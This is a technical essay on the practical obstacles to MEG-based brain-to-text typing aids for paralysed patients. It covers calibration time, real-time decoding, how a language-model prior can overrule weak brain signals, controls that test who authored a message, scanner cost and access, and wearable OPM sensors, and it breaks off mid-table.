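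The artificial signals worked just as well for the 32 other listeners, who had heard a reading of the same kind of text. Word lengths are the same for every listener, so a decoder that relies on them will appear to transfer easily to new people and to need almost no personal data. *LibriBrain100* shows this pattern, and word lengths may explain part of it. Version 2 does not use windows aligned to words or keys, so this objection does not apply to its gain from pooling.

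The benchmark is also noisy for rare words. The test data in *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) contain the word "he" 153 times but "good" only five times, so one lucky guess changes the result for "good" by 20 points. Both words count equally towards the overall score.

The other reason for doubt is that listening decoders transfer more easily between people than typing decoders. Everyone who hears a recording receives the same sounds at the same moments, and the audiobook provides the labels. People who type the same sentence differ in speed, rhythm and which fingers they use, and paralysed people will differ further according to their injury. When researchers removed the timing shortcut, their best listening decoder used 66 hours of training recordings from a single person. Pre-training may well reduce the amount of recording needed for typing too, particularly since MEG-XL's first stage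 included recordings of movement, but nobody has shown by how much.

### What one patient would have to give

A patient would need more than ten hours in the scanner to complete as many sentences as a healthy volunteer does in ten. The v2 participants completed about 244 sentences an hour, or one every 15 seconds. The slower of the two implant users typed at most 47 characters a minute. At that speed, "cars are not allowed on this road" takes 42 seconds. With eight more seconds to hear the sentence and prepare, the patient would complete 72 sentences of that length an hour.

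| Calibration | Sentences | Time at 72 an hour | Weeks at two hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| As for the typing implant | 30 | 25 minutes | under 1 |
| One hour of attempts | 72 | 1 hour | under 1 |
| A tenth of v2's amount | 244 | 3.4 hours | 2 |
| As for v2 | 2,444 | 34 hours | 17 |

An hour of this patient's attempts contains less than a third as many letters as an hour of a volunteer's typing, and how well the decoder learns probably depends on the number of letters. Measuring training data in hours therefore makes the curve from healthy typists look too favourable for this patient.

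Fatigue would reduce both the quantity and the quality of the data. Spending an hour attempting movements that never happen, with no feedback on whether the attempts worked, is dull and demanding. Patients with poor working memory may also forget the end of a long sentence before they reach it. If a patient skips words, the labels will be wrong, and the researchers may not notice. Short sentences would help, as would breaks every few minutes and regular checks on whether the patient finished the last sentence. The researchers should also plot accuracy against time within each session. If accuracy falls steadily after 20 minutes, a longer session would mostly add bad data.

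Recordings from different days do not match exactly either. MEG has no implanted electrodes that can shift, but the head never returns to exactly the same place in the fixed helmet. The field weakens with the square of the distance, so if an active patch of cortex is 5 centimetres from a sensor on Monday and 6 centimetres away on Thursday, the field at that sensor falls by 31%. Sensors on the other side are then closer to the head and register a stronger field. Software can correct for much of this, and Mantegna and colleagues used it on their recordings, but it cannot correct for a new medicine, a bad night's sleep or a patient who has found a different way of attempting the movements.

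Any test of a decoder for patients should therefore use recordings from a day not used to train it. The work on timing shortcuts kept whole sessions apart in this way. If training and test sentences come from the same session, the decoder may look far better than it will be the next morning. Researchers could also use the drop in performance between days to estimate how much daily recalibration to plan for. A patient might accept recalibrating with 20 sentences each morning but not 200.

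In ALS, the brain changes while researchers are collecting data, so after a 17-week calibration the earliest recordings might no longer match the patient's current signal. Starting the ALS study while people can still type would help with this too, because a keyboard would supply every label for the first recordings. Later sessions of attempted typing would then only have to update a decoder already trained on that person. Nobody has tried this with MEG, and participants would have to spend hours in a scanner, when they have few good months left, for an aid that may never work for them.

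## Producing live messages that are the patient's own

A calibrated decoder would still have to work in conversation, where nobody knows the right sentence in advance and a nurse may act on whatever appears on the screen. The message has to arrive soon enough to be useful and be the patient's own. The v2 experiment tested neither requirement, because the volunteers typed sentences chosen by the researchers and never saw the output.

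### Whether version 2 works in real time

In its announcement, Meta calls v2 a pipeline "capable of real-time sentence decoding". Zhang and colleagues use "real-time" in the abstract only to describe the recordings. The Decoder, reporting on the full paper, lists real-time capability as something v2 still lacks. Meta's claim is therefore about what the pipeline might do, and v2 has not yet produced live text for a user.

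Part of the confusion is that "real time" can mean several things. Version 2 can decode without keystroke times, as a live aid for paralysed people would have to, but it can do this equally well on a recording made months ago. It could probably also produce a sentence soon after the person finishes typing, because a language model the size of Qwen3-4B can write seven words in about a second on a good graphics processor. Meta may mean only this by "capable".

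Showing each letter while the person is still typing is much harder. The aligner cannot form a word until the encoder has found the space after it, and Meta trained Qwen3-4B to correct whole sentences. Version 1 had the same limitation, and Lévy and colleagues suggested adapting a real-time design from speech recognition or systems that read muscle signals.

According to ScienceBlog, the typing implant already runs continuously at the user's own pace, without a fixed decoding window or a beep before each letter. The data that Jude and colleagues released include its real-time output. Even with electrodes in the brain, immediate output is less accurate than text corrected afterwards. Lévy and colleagues cite an implant for attempted handwriting that had a character error rate (CER) just below 6%, which a correction model applied afterwards cut to less than 1%.

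For a slow typist, however, waiting for the whole sentence is worse. At 47 characters a minute, a sentence of 33 characters takes 42 seconds, and if it comes out wrong the patient has to start again. With live letters and a delete key, they could repair it as they went. Suppose the decoder reads each attempted key correctly with probability $p$, including the delete key. A correct reading brings the text one step closer to the intended sentence and a wrong one takes it one step further away, so a sentence of $n$ characters needs on average

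$$\frac{n}{2p-1}$$

attempts. The v2 encoder alone has an average CER of 28%. If $p$ were 0.72, the sentence would take 33/0.44, or 75 attempts. Allowing an extra half-second to check each letter, that is a little over two minutes, or about three words a minute, and the finished sentence would be correct.

A patient who had to repeat whole sentences, and got one in ten right, would need seven minutes. Live feedback might therefore help an average user more than a better language model would. But this calculation depends heavily on the encoder's error rate. A live encoder could have a higher error rate than the v2 encoder because it could not use the rest of the recording to identify a letter. If the rate rose to 40%, the same sentence would take 165 attempts, and at 50% the patient would never finish.

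### What a live system has to do for itself

In the experiments, the researchers knew when each person was typing. A live decoder has to detect when the patient is typing, or it will try to decode brain activity while the patient is resting or listening to a visitor. If a detector checked once a second and wrongly reported typing 0.1% of the time, it would start the decoder by mistake about seven times in a two-hour session. Each false start could produce a sentence the patient never attempted.

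In the 2021 speech implant study by Moses and colleagues, a separate program detected the start and end of each attempted word. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* suggests that a non-invasive system could make detection easier by having people attempt words one at a time. Patients who can control their eyes could look up to start the decoder and look up again to stop it. This would also protect their privacy, since the decoder would run only when they chose.

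Noise removal also has to change. For v1, Lévy and colleagues kept frequencies between 0.1 and 20 hertz, using the default settings of MNE-Python, a standard analysis program. For a cut-off as low as 0.1 hertz, the default filter spans about 33 seconds, half of it after the moment being filtered. This does no harm on a stored recording, but a live system would have to wait more than 16 seconds or use a filter that needs only past data. Analysts also often rescale each sensor by its typical level over the entire recording. A live system could use the last few minutes instead, though a passing lorry or a shift in the patient's position would then disturb the scaling for longer. Researchers can estimate how much these changes would impair decoding by replaying old recordings and giving the decoder only the data that would have arrived by each moment.

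Patients who read their own output as feedback will move their eyes, which v1 prevented by showing no letters on the screen, and will probably hesitate when they notice a mistake. Neither the v1 nor the v2 recordings include examples of this for the decoder to learn from. Reading the letters aloud to the patient would avoid the eye movements but add the brain's response to sound, so calibration should include sessions with whichever kind of feedback the patient will use.

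The keyboard needs changes too. Version 1 had a separate class for each of the 26 letters and the space, but only one for all digits and one for every other character. It had no delete key, and it could not distinguish a 2 from an 8, which matters if the message is about a dose. Patients could spell numbers out as words, but they would need to type more letters.

### How a language model can overrule the patient

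When the brain signal is weak, a language model tends to fill the gap with something plausible, and faster output would make this fault more dangerous. For example, v2 turned a sentence about cars into one about falling down the stairs. A nurse would probably question that message, but would be more likely to miss a false sentence that suits a hospital ward.

Many decoders extend v1's letter-by-letter score to whole sentences and choose the sentence with the highest total:

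$$\text{score} = \log p_{\text{brain}} + \lambda \log p_{\text{LM}}$$

Here $p_{\text{brain}}$ measures how well the recording fits the sentence, $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's estimate of how likely the sentence is, made without the recording (the prior), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prior.

Suppose a patient attempts to type "I am now cold". The only rival is "I am not cold", which differs by one key, and W and T are both on the top row and both belong to the left hand. The recording favours the correct word by three to one, but the language model considers "not" nine times as likely. With $\lambda = 1$, adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities:

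| | "now" (intended) | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| From the brain signal | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| From the language model | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Final probability | 25% | 75% |

The decoder writes "I am not cold" and the patient gets no blanket, even though the brain signal favoured "now". Halving the weight of the prior makes "I am now cold" equally likely. Better evidence also helps. If the patient made three attempts and each independently favoured "now" by three to one, the combined evidence would favour it by 27 to 1 and would outweigh the prior.

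Version 2 has no single number like $\lambda$ that a clinician could turn down, because Qwen3-4B mixes the brain's contribution with the language model's. Displaying the encoder's raw letters beside the finished sentence would restore some of the separation. If the letters were "i am now colf" and the finished sentence had "not" in place of "now", a careful reader would question the "not".

Laboratory scoring can hide this hazard because it treats the assigned sentence as the correct answer. One volunteer in the EEG part of the v1 study had to type "el procesador ejecuta la instrucción" (the processor executes the instruction) but began with "ordenador" (computer) instead. The scoring would have counted a decoder as right if it restored "procesador", even though a patient's message would have been "ordenador".

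### What the timing-shortcut study found

Word length, like the language model, can be a source of text other than the brain. It is the shortcut that can make listening decoders seem to transfer easily between people. Jayalath and Parker Jones found it in the decoder from *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, an influential study of people listening to speech or reading. That decoder took three seconds of recording from the start of each word and processed all the words of a sentence together. According to the study, processing them together improved word identification by 50% on average over treating words separately.

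Nearly all neighbouring windows overlap. If one word starts at 10.0 seconds and the next at 10.2, the second window contains almost the same signal as the first, shifted by 0.2 seconds. A network can find this shift, which is roughly the length of the first word, by lining up the duplicate stretches.

Jayalath and Parker Jones trained versions of this decoder on recordings of the 80-hour listener in *LibriBrain100*. They measured how often each version identified the right word out of 50, weighting all words equally, so random guessing would score 2%.

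| What the network received | Words identified |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with the same overlaps | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| Artificial signal without overlaps | 5.8% |
| Real MEG, each word separately | 9.5% |

The artificial signal was made of random pulses unrelated to the speech, but it reproduced almost the whole gain. It did the same in two other sets of listening recordings. In the original study, processing words together helped in seven of the nine datasets. The two exceptions came from reading experiments that showed every word for the same length of time.

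Brain2Qwerty v1, by contrast, passed the equivalent test, with a character accuracy of 34.9% on real MEG and only 6.8% on artificial signals.

### Two weak sources of evidence

Combining several recordings of the same word and adding a language model both helped much more once the network treated each word separately. To test this, Jayalath and Parker Jones built a benchmark of 200 requests that a patient might make. The 100 core requests include "Can you give me some water?" and "Do not put that on my head." The prompt for the language model, Qwen3-8B, described a patient making a short request to hospital staff.

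| Core requests | Word error rate (WER) | Sentences entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% | 2.0% |
| Brain and language model, one recording per word | 65.6% | 6.4% |
| Brain and language model, five recordings per word | 36.6% | 26.0% |

With five recordings per word and no language model, the WER was 74.3%. The brain signal and the language model were each wrong on about three words in four when used alone, but on only about one in three when combined. They complement each other because the brain signal was particularly useful for verbs and the language model for small grammatical words. With a single recording, however, the brain signal improved on the language model by only eight points, so most of the correct words could have come from a program whose only information about the patient was that they were in hospital.

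The best weight for the prior also fell as the evidence improved, from 1.5 with one recording per word to 1 with two and 0.5 with three or more. In the example about feeling cold, a weight of 1.5 would make the wrong sentence nine times as likely as the right one. A decoder tuned for the lowest average error will therefore tend to give the language model the most influence over messages from patients with the weakest signals, who may also be the least able to object.

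To provide five recordings per word, a patient would have to attempt every word five times. If each attempt took three seconds, a seven-word request would take 105 seconds. The extra attempts make messages safer, because the share of sentences containing an error fell from 94% to 74%, but they do not produce more correct sentences for the same effort. Five passes through the words gave 26 perfect sentences per 100, or 5.2 per pass, compared with 6.4 from a single pass.

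The benchmark also resembles hospital use less than its sentences suggest. The researchers assembled each request from recordings made while a healthy listener heard the separate words in audiobooks and other speech, so nobody heard, spoke or attempted a whole request. They also told the decoder when each word started and how many words there were. Every word had to occur several times in those recordings, which limited the choice of requests, and none of the 200 contains "pain", "breathe" or "toilet". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped to write the requests, which may have made them easier for another language model to predict. On the 100 more varied requests, the WER with five recordings was 44.8%.

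Jayalath and Parker Jones compare their result with the 2021 implant of Moses and colleagues, which had a median WER of 25.6% on a 50-word vocabulary. The implant's user was paralysed and was trying to speak, so the two figures measure very different achievements. Jayalath and Parker Jones do not yet regard their method as a practical interface.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to read the decoded sentence back and ask the patient to confirm it. This takes about five seconds if they can answer with their eyes, which adds little to the 42 seconds of typing. How well this works depends on how reliably the system reads the answer. The table assumes that 28% of decoded sentences are right, as for the best v2 participant, and that the patient always knows whether the sentence is correct.

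| Yes/no answers read correctly | Accepted messages that are right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 97% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 74% | 53% |

The last row is for a patient who has no eye control and answers by attempting a key press with the left or right hand. It assumes that the scanner would distinguish the two as well as it did for v1's typists. Nearly half of the messages the patient appeared to confirm would then be wrong. Asking several times would help, but each repetition takes time and the errors may not be independent.

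Offering the patient several candidate sentences makes better use of a failed attempt, because in the patient-request benchmark the program often had a better candidate than the one it chose. Reading out three seven-word candidates takes about eight seconds at conversational speed, and pausing for an answer after each might add six more. This would slow a patient who types ten words a minute to seven or eight. The list must include "none of these", and the patient has to make the choice. If a tired patient gives no clear answer and a relative picks the most likely sentence, the message is partly the relative's.

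Alternatives also cannot help with words the decoder never proposes. *Technical Report MEG2text* found that some words never reached a retrained listening decoder's ten best guesses, even though the brain signal carried information about them. Before giving a decoder to a patient, researchers should check which words it can produce, starting with the names of family members and medicines.

A decoder can also withhold its output and prompt the patient to try again. This is better than producing a made-up sentence, provided the decoder's confidence reflects the recording and not just how natural the sentence sounds. Agreement between repeated attempts is one useful sign. When Jayalath and Parker Jones ignored the agreement between the five recordings of a word, the WER rose from 36.6% to 49.3%.

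A strict rule would release a message only if two attempts produced the same sentence. If 28% of attempts were right and successes were independent, both would be right 8% of the time, and each correct message would take 18 minutes. If the same sentences always succeeded, each correct message would take five minutes. The language model might still bias both attempts towards the same wrong sentence. A confidence threshold on a single attempt would be faster. If it withheld 60% of attempts, each released message would take an average of 2.5 attempts, or 105 seconds.

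Restricting the vocabulary takes no extra time per message and can reduce errors considerably. Describing the patient's situation in the language model's prompt can too. On the core requests, the prompt about a patient in hospital gave a WER of 36.6%, compared with 55.2% for the bare prompt "Sentence:". But the hospital prompt also makes unusual messages harder to send, such as a request to change a will or a report of mistreatment by staff, because it makes the decoder less likely to write them. With a restricted vocabulary, every error also looks like a reasonable request.

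Different rules may work best for different messages. A request for water could be sent after one confirmation, since a mistake would do little harm. For a decision about treatment, the patient should spell out the key words with the language model switched off and confirm the result on another day, preferably with their eyes.

### Testing who wrote the message

Asking a patient to confirm a message does not protect them if the "yes" also comes from somewhere else. Facilitated communication shows the harm that can follow. The method spread from Australia to the United States around 1990. A helper supported the hand or arm of a person who could not speak, often someone with autism, while the person typed. The messages were fluent and sometimes moving, and families and professionals believed them. Some messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, and courts and social services acted on them.

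In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested the method with 12 people at a residential centre in New York State. They showed each person a picture and sometimes showed the helper a different one. The typed answers never named a picture that only the disabled person had seen, but several named the picture shown to the helper. Most helpers did not realise that they were guiding the person's hand.

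Rom Houben's case is closer to that of the patients in question here. Houben was a Belgian man whose doctors had thought him unconscious for 23 years after a car accident, until brain scans suggested otherwise. In 2009 newspapers around the world printed messages he had apparently typed with a helper's support. The neurologist Steven Laureys then arranged for Houben to see or hear 15 objects and words while the helper was out of the room. When the helper returned and Houben was asked to name them, none of the typed answers was correct.

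A language model could take the helper's place without anyone touching the patient. It produces fluent text that fits the situation, which relatives are likely to want to believe. But unlike the families of the 1990s, researchers can rerun the software as often as they like with the patient's input removed.

The first check is to feed the decoder noise. Jayalath and Parker Jones matched their noise to the average and variability of real MEG at every sensor and moment, and the WER with the language model was 97.1%. For a patient, researchers should also test the decoder on recordings of an empty scanner and of the patient resting. A safe system would abstain almost every time, and the share of these tests that produced a confident sentence would show how often it invents messages.

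However, a decoder might fail on noise only because noise looks unlike a brain recording. Researchers should therefore also shuffle real recordings, giving the decoder the patient's brain activity from one sentence and scoring its output against another. In the patient-request benchmark, shuffling raised the WER from 36.6% to 88.3%. Both the noise and shuffling controls did worse than the language model alone, which had a WER of 73.8%, because misleading signals pulled the model away from likely requests. In a typing trial, researchers should swap only sentences of similar length from the same day, so that a mismatch in length or session cannot explain a drop in accuracy. If accuracy barely fell after the swap, the patient's attempt would not be determining the text.

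These two checks need sentences that the researchers already know, but testing spontaneous messages requires questions whose answers only the patient knows. One design would use pictures of 20 everyday objects. A computer would choose two at random and show them to the patient in the shielded room, then a tone would indicate which one to type. Relatives and operators would see nothing until the end, and the language model would receive no information about the choice. With only one picture, the decoder might pick up the brain's response to seeing the object rather than the patient's message. On some trials the tone would mean "type nothing", and any text would count as a failure.

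Because the computer picks the word at random, a decoder biased towards one word would still be right only one time in 20. Over ten questions, it would get three or more right by luck about 1% of the time. A decoder that read 45% of words correctly, as the v2 encoder does without a language model, would get three or more right about 90% of the time. Ten questions would take less than ten minutes, which is short compared with the hours of calibration. An independent group should hold the answers and run the analysis, to avoid a repeat of the retracted study of completely locked-in patients.

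Researchers would need to repeat the test after every change to the language model, and regularly for patients with ALS, because the model's prior could gradually determine more of the output as the signal fades. They should also tell families beforehand what a failure would mean. Houben's failed test discredited the typed messages, but it gave no reason to doubt the scans that had suggested he was conscious.

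## Putting a conventional MEG scanner within a patient's reach

A patient can use an MEG typing aid only where there is an MEG scanner. In February 2025 Jean-Rémi King, who leads Meta's Brain & AI team, told *MIT Technology Review* that the research was not aimed at products, saying "I don't think there is a path for products because it's too difficult." Tom's Hardware's *Meta develops 'hat' for typing text by thinking*, which repeated his remarks, mentioned the scanner's price of about $2 million, its need for a shielded room and the loss of signal when the user's head moves. King was talking about Brain2Qwerty v1, but v2 needs the same kind of scanner.

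### What a hospital has to install

The sensors in a conventional scanner (SQUIDs) are tiny loops of superconducting material, which carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. A magnetic field passing through a loop changes the voltage across it, and the loop is sensitive enough to detect the brain's field. Liquid helium in an insulated tank keeps the loops at about −269 °C.

BCBL's scanner is a Triux Neo, made by the Finnish company Megin. According to BCBL, 102 of its 306 sensors are magnetometers, which measure the magnetic field, and 204 are gradiometers, which measure how much the field differs between two neighbouring points. A passing lorry produces almost the same field at both points, so its effect largely cancels out in a gradiometer. A source in the brain is only centimetres away, so its field differs clearly between the two points.

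Helium boils off continuously. An Italian scanner described in *Analyzing Information Exchange in Parkinson's Disease via Eigenvector Centrality* runs for about a week on one refill. In 2015, helium cost well over $10 a litre (Imaging Technology News), but a recycler can turn the escaping gas back into liquid. BCBL's scanner has one. *Revolutionizing Pediatric Neurophysiology With Magnetoencephalography* (Edgar, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that most new scanners do too, and describes helium as much less of a financial problem than it used to be.

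Helium recycling may still limit the hours when patients can use the scanner. In the manual for the previous Triux model, Elekta (2017) lists a separate position in which the machine re-liquefies its helium and cannot take measurements. If the Neo works the same way, staff would have to reserve part of the day or night for recycling.

The helmet is rigid because it forms part of the helium tank. In the Italian scanner, 2 centimetres of insulation separate the sensors from the outer surface. Edgar and colleagues note that most helmets are big enough for all but the largest 5% of men's heads. A smaller head is further from some of the sensors, which weakens the signal, and has more room to move. A patient whose neck is bent forward, or who needs a moulded headrest, may not fit into the helmet.

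The scanner also needs a shielded room. The Italian room has two layers of mu-metal, an alloy that diverts slowly changing magnetic fields around the interior, and one of aluminium, in which rapidly changing fields set up currents that oppose them. It reduces interference by a factor of 100,000 at 20 hertz, but by only about 56 at 0.01 hertz. Lifts and traffic produce slow disturbances, which limit where a hospital can put the room. BCBL supplements its room with active shielding, which generates a field to counteract interference.

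Shielded rooms vary greatly in size and weight. The one at the University of California San Diego has six layers and weighs 26 tonnes, and engineers had to take it apart to move it to a new building, according to the university's Qualcomm Institute. *Neuromagnetism “On the Cheap”* describes a "lightweight" room that measures 2.8 by 3 metres on the outside and is 2.8 metres high. It would take up only about 8 square metres of floor, but it would be too tall for most bedrooms and would still need about 84 square metres of mu-metal. The electronics and the operator need more space outside the room.

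Some engineers are trying to build the shield into the scanner. *Superconducting Self-Shielded and Zero-Boil-Off Magnetoencephalogram Systems* reports testing such a design on an artificial signal source, not on a person.

A scanner also needs trained staff. The University of Jyväskylä's *Preparing the lab* requires operators to tune the sensors and record the empty room before each session, and to keep people out from under the scanner until a green light confirms that the heavy unit above is secure. A typing aid could do without the specialists a hospital needs to interpret scans of people with epilepsy, but it would need someone to run the decoder and carers to move the patient. Trained people are scarce. Edgar and colleagues describe an apprenticeship of several years, and UT Southwestern's *A MEG powerhouse* (2025) reports that two doctors from Dallas had to travel to Houston for training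 before their own centre opened.

### Price and availability

The $2 million reported in the press is plausible for the scanner alone. The US National Institutes of Health awarded that amount for a new scanner in San Diego, according to the Qualcomm Institute's *UC San Diego Researchers Awarded $2 Million from NIH*, and the university reused its old shielded room.

A complete installation costs more. Edgar and colleagues estimate that a high-end EEG laboratory costs over $300,000 and an MEG laboratory up to ten times as much, or roughly $3 million including the room. UT Southwestern needed $6 million in capital funding to bring its scanner into service. The room may account for part of the difference. Edgar and colleagues expect it to cost several hundred thousand dollars, but Margolis, Nelson and colleagues (2025) say in *Modality-level obstacles and initiatives to improve representation*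 that installing one can cost millions.

The Engineer's *Liquid-nitrogen-cooled sensors could improve brain research* gives a purchase price of about €3 million for a conventional MEG scanner and running costs of €200,000 a year. These figures are old, and recyclers have since reduced the helium bill, but a hospital still has to pay for a service contract and usually a technologist.

*Gratifying Gizmos for Research and Clinical MEG* counted more than 200 MEG devices in use worldwide in 2022, many of them in research laboratories that do not treat patients. UT Southwestern puts the number of clinical MEG sites in the United States at fewer than 50, while Nebraska Medicine's *Advanced brain mapping for epilepsy evaluation at the MEG Center* (2025) counts 24 that use MEG to assess people for epilepsy surgery. Schuele and Arnold (2026), in *NAEC Update*, report 341 accredited epilepsy centres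 in the country, or about 14 for each of those 24 sites.

Epilepsy centres share MEG scanners. *MEG in MRI-Negative Patients with Focal Epilepsy* describes regional arrangements around scanners in Erlangen and Salzburg. *Magnetoencephalography* reports that the scanner at Wake Forest Baptist Health in North Carolina was the only clinical one between Alabama and Maryland in 2018, and that patients came from as far away as New York and Missouri. Sharing a distant scanner is feasible because many people with epilepsy have only one MEG scan in their lives. Even so, *Indications for Inpatient Magnetoencephalography in Children* notes that an outpatient scan can be difficult or impossible for families who live far from a centre. Someone who needed a dozen sessions for calibration would probably have to stay near the scanner.

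### What a visit would involve

A wheelchair has to stay outside the shielded room, because magnetic interference from its steel frame and motors would mask the brain's signal. Most hoists contain steel too, so carers would have to move the patient onto a non-magnetic trolley outside the room or lift them by hand onto the scanner's couch or chair.

When the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2024), cleared the Triux Neo for sale, it listed three patient positions: lying flat, reclined and upright. The older model used for comparison allowed only the first two. The upright position matters for people with ALS because weak breathing muscles can make lying flat difficult. It would be sensible to use whichever position suits the patient for both calibration and communication.

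According to the Martinos Center's *Clinical MEG Lab*, staff at Massachusetts General Hospital spend 30 to 45 minutes attaching an EEG cap and other electrodes, and the patient then lies still for 50 minutes. A typing aid would not need the EEG cap, so preparation would be shorter. Each v2 volunteer provided ten hours of recordings, which would take 12 visits at 50 minutes per visit.

#### Keeping track of the head

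A conventional MEG helmet cannot move with the head, so the system must correct for head movement. Staff attach small coils to the patient's head, and the scanner uses the coils' signals to track the head's position. Software then estimates what the sensors would have recorded if the head had stayed still.

In tests that Megin submitted to the FDA, twenty healthy adults and ten children received sounds and touches while they kept their heads still, changed position twice or moved continuously. After correction for movement, the brain's response to touch appeared, on average, within 10 millimetres of its location with the head still. The response to sound persisted through brief shifts of position, but continuous movement distorted it because moving the head activated the motor cortex and the neck muscles.

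This distortion would be a more serious problem for typing than for most epilepsy scans. Software can correct for head position, but it cannot remove the brain activity that moved the head, which comes from the same strip of cortex as the finger signals. An error of 10 millimetres may also be as large as the distance between the areas for neighbouring fingers. A decoder needs each finger's pattern to stay the same, even though it does not have to locate these areas, and the FDA tests did not measure whether the patterns stay the same.

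Many paralysed patients would move less than the volunteers did. Padding could keep a patient's head from slowly slumping, but not from jerking during a cough or spasm. Correction for head movement would also have to run in real time, whereas laboratories usually apply it after the recording.

#### Ventilators, pumps and implants

Metal in the body can disturb an MEG recording, but it does not endanger the patient as it can in an MRI machine. The Martinos Center generally accepts people with pacemakers, shunts, and nerve or brain stimulators, but recommends switching devices off if possible. Its advice for patients lists cochlear implants as acceptable, but its checklist for doctors rules them out unless removed.

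Switching off a stimulator for one scan is very different from switching it off every day in order to talk. Some devices, such as pacemakers, have to stay on. A feeding pump could pause for an hour, while an infusion pump might work from outside the room through a longer line. For implanted devices, researchers would have to rely on software to remove the interference, which does not always work. *MEG language mapping using a novel automatic ECD algorithm* analysed 21 of about 40 patients and required, among other conditions, that their recordings be free of interference from nerve stimulators, braces and shunts.

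Ventilators are not on the Martinos Center's list. A hospital could try keeping the ventilator outside the scanner room and running a longer breathing tube through the wall, if the patient's doctors considered that safe. The patient's chest would still rise and fall, moving the head slightly with each breath. At 15 breaths a minute, this would cause interference at 0.25 hertz, within the 0.1 to 20 hertz range that v1 used. Filtering out everything below 0.5 hertz would remove the main breathing rhythm, but might also remove part of the typing signal. Researchers could find out how much of that signal would be lost by applying the filter to the public v1 recordings and retraining the decoder, before asking anyone on a ventilator to take part.

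#### The caregiver's place

Both the Martinos Center and Nebraska Medicine allow a relative to stay in the room, which would often be essential for a locked-in patient. Elekta's manual lists an intercom and a video camera as options, but a patient who cannot speak cannot use an intercom to report pain or trouble breathing. Someone would have to watch the patient's eyes, in the room or through a camera close enough to show a blink, and be ready to clear saliva from the throat. That person should have no metal on them and sit where they cannot see the prompts during tests of who is writing the messages.

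#### What epilepsy centres already do

Epilepsy centres scan people with severe disabilities. Nebraska Medicine describes a 14-year-old with Rasmussen encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, who had 50 seizures a day, could no longer speak or walk, and depended on a feeding tube. The scan showed that the child's language areas had moved to the right half of the brain, so surgeons could disconnect the left half. A year later the child was speaking and walking.

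Some of these centres' methods would suit a typing aid. The Martinos Center lets nervous patients visit the room before the day of the scan, offers breaks and permits oral anti-anxiety medicine. Drowsiness from the medicine could, however, weaken a patient's attempts to type. Nebraska Medicine can leave out the EEG electrodes for patients who cannot tolerate them.

But patients have to do much less during an epilepsy scan. Nebraska Medicine obtains 95% of its diagnostic data while patients are asleep, and the Martinos Center can discard the parts of a recording in which the patient moved. A person using a typing aid has to stay awake, concentrate, and repeat any sentence spoiled by movement. Epilepsy centres have therefore shown that severely disabled people can get into the scanner, but not that they could work in it for an hour.

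### Ten hours of calibration or a year of conversation

BCBL charges outside non-profit organisations €500 an hour and companies €1,000. A typical session lasts an hour and a half. Edgar and colleagues put the research rate in the United States at $300 to $700 an hour. The table applies BCBL's rates to different amounts of use.

| Use | Hours | Non-profit rate | Company rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, as for v2 | 10 | €5,000 | €10,000 |
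| Calibration with as many sentences as v2, for a slow typist | 34 | €17,000 | €34,000 |
| One hour a week for a year | 52 | €26,000 | €52,000 |
| Two hours a day for a year | 730 | €365,000 | €730,000 |
| Sixteen hours a day for a year | 5,840 | €2.9 million | €5.8 million |

A research grant could easily cover the cost of calibration. Using the scanner throughout the waking day, as people use their voices, would cost about as much each year as buying a scanner.

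Even two hours a day would be expensive for what the patient could say. Each correct word would cost about €1.40 at the six a minute estimated earlier for the best v2 participant's success rate, and about €12 at the 0.7 a minute estimated for a 3% success rate.

Patients could reduce the cost by sharing a scanner. If four people each used it for two hours a day, each person's share would be €87,500 a year. This is based on The Engineer's figures and a working life of 20 years, which give annual costs of €150,000 for the purchase and €200,000 for running the scanner. It excludes transport and the extra staff needed to move and look after the patients, and may also exclude the shielded room.

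However, there would not be enough scanners. If the 24 to 50 clinical sites in the United States stopped scanning everyone else and each took four patients a day, they could serve about 100 to 200 people. At the Norwegian rate, roughly 3,000 Americans would be locked in after a brain injury.

An hour a week is more realistic. Someone with no other reliable way to communicate might use it to discuss treatment with a doctor or talk to their family, and for that person it could be worth €26,000 a year. But recalibrating the decoder would take up part of each session, and the patient would still need another way to call a nurse at night.

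## Replacing the scanner with wearable sensors

To communicate every day, a patient would need sensors that work where they live. According to The Decoder, the v2 researchers see portable MEG sensors that work at room temperature as the route to clinical use. Optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs) fit that description, but most need a background magnetic field of almost zero, which usually requires a shielded room.

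### How an OPM turns a magnetic field into a change of light

The core of an OPM is a small glass cell of rubidium vapour. Rubidium is a metal whose atoms behave like tiny magnets. A heater keeps the cell at about 120 °C, because cooler vapour would contain too few atoms. A laser shines through the cell. At first the atoms point in all directions and absorb much of the light. As they absorb it, they gradually line up with the beam, and atoms that have lined up can no longer absorb light. The vapour becomes nearly transparent, and a detector on the far side receives a strong beam.

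A magnetic field at right angles to the beam turns the atoms out of line, so they start to absorb light again and less of it reaches the detector. The sensor uses this drop in light to measure the field.

A field pointing left dims the light exactly as much as one pointing right, so brightness alone doesn't give the direction. Small coils inside the sensor therefore add a field of their own that swings back and forth hundreds of times a second, and the electronics measure how the light varies in step with it. The resulting output $S$ depends on the outside field $B$ roughly as

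$$S(B) \propto \frac{B}{1 + (B/W)^2}$$

where $W$ is a constant of the sensor, typically some nanotesla (a nanotesla, nT, is 10⁻⁹ tesla). When $B$ is much smaller than $W$, the output is proportional to the field. As $B$ approaches $W$ the output levels off, and beyond that it falls, so two different fields can give the same reading. Most of the practical difficulties with OPMs follow from this curve.

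"Room temperature" means only that the sensor needs no cooling. The vapour inside is hotter than boiling water, but insulation keeps the outside comfortable against the skin.

In *A novel, robust, and portable platform for magnetoencephalography using optically-pumped magnetometers*, Schofield, Hill and colleagues (2024) built a helmet of 64 OPMs that each measure the field in three directions. They acknowledge that OPMs are noisier than superconducting sensors, respond to a narrower band of frequencies and tolerate much smaller fields. The table compares their figures with typical ones for a conventional scanner. A femtotesla (fT) is 10⁻¹⁵ tesla.

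| | Superconducting sensor | OPM |
|---|---|---|
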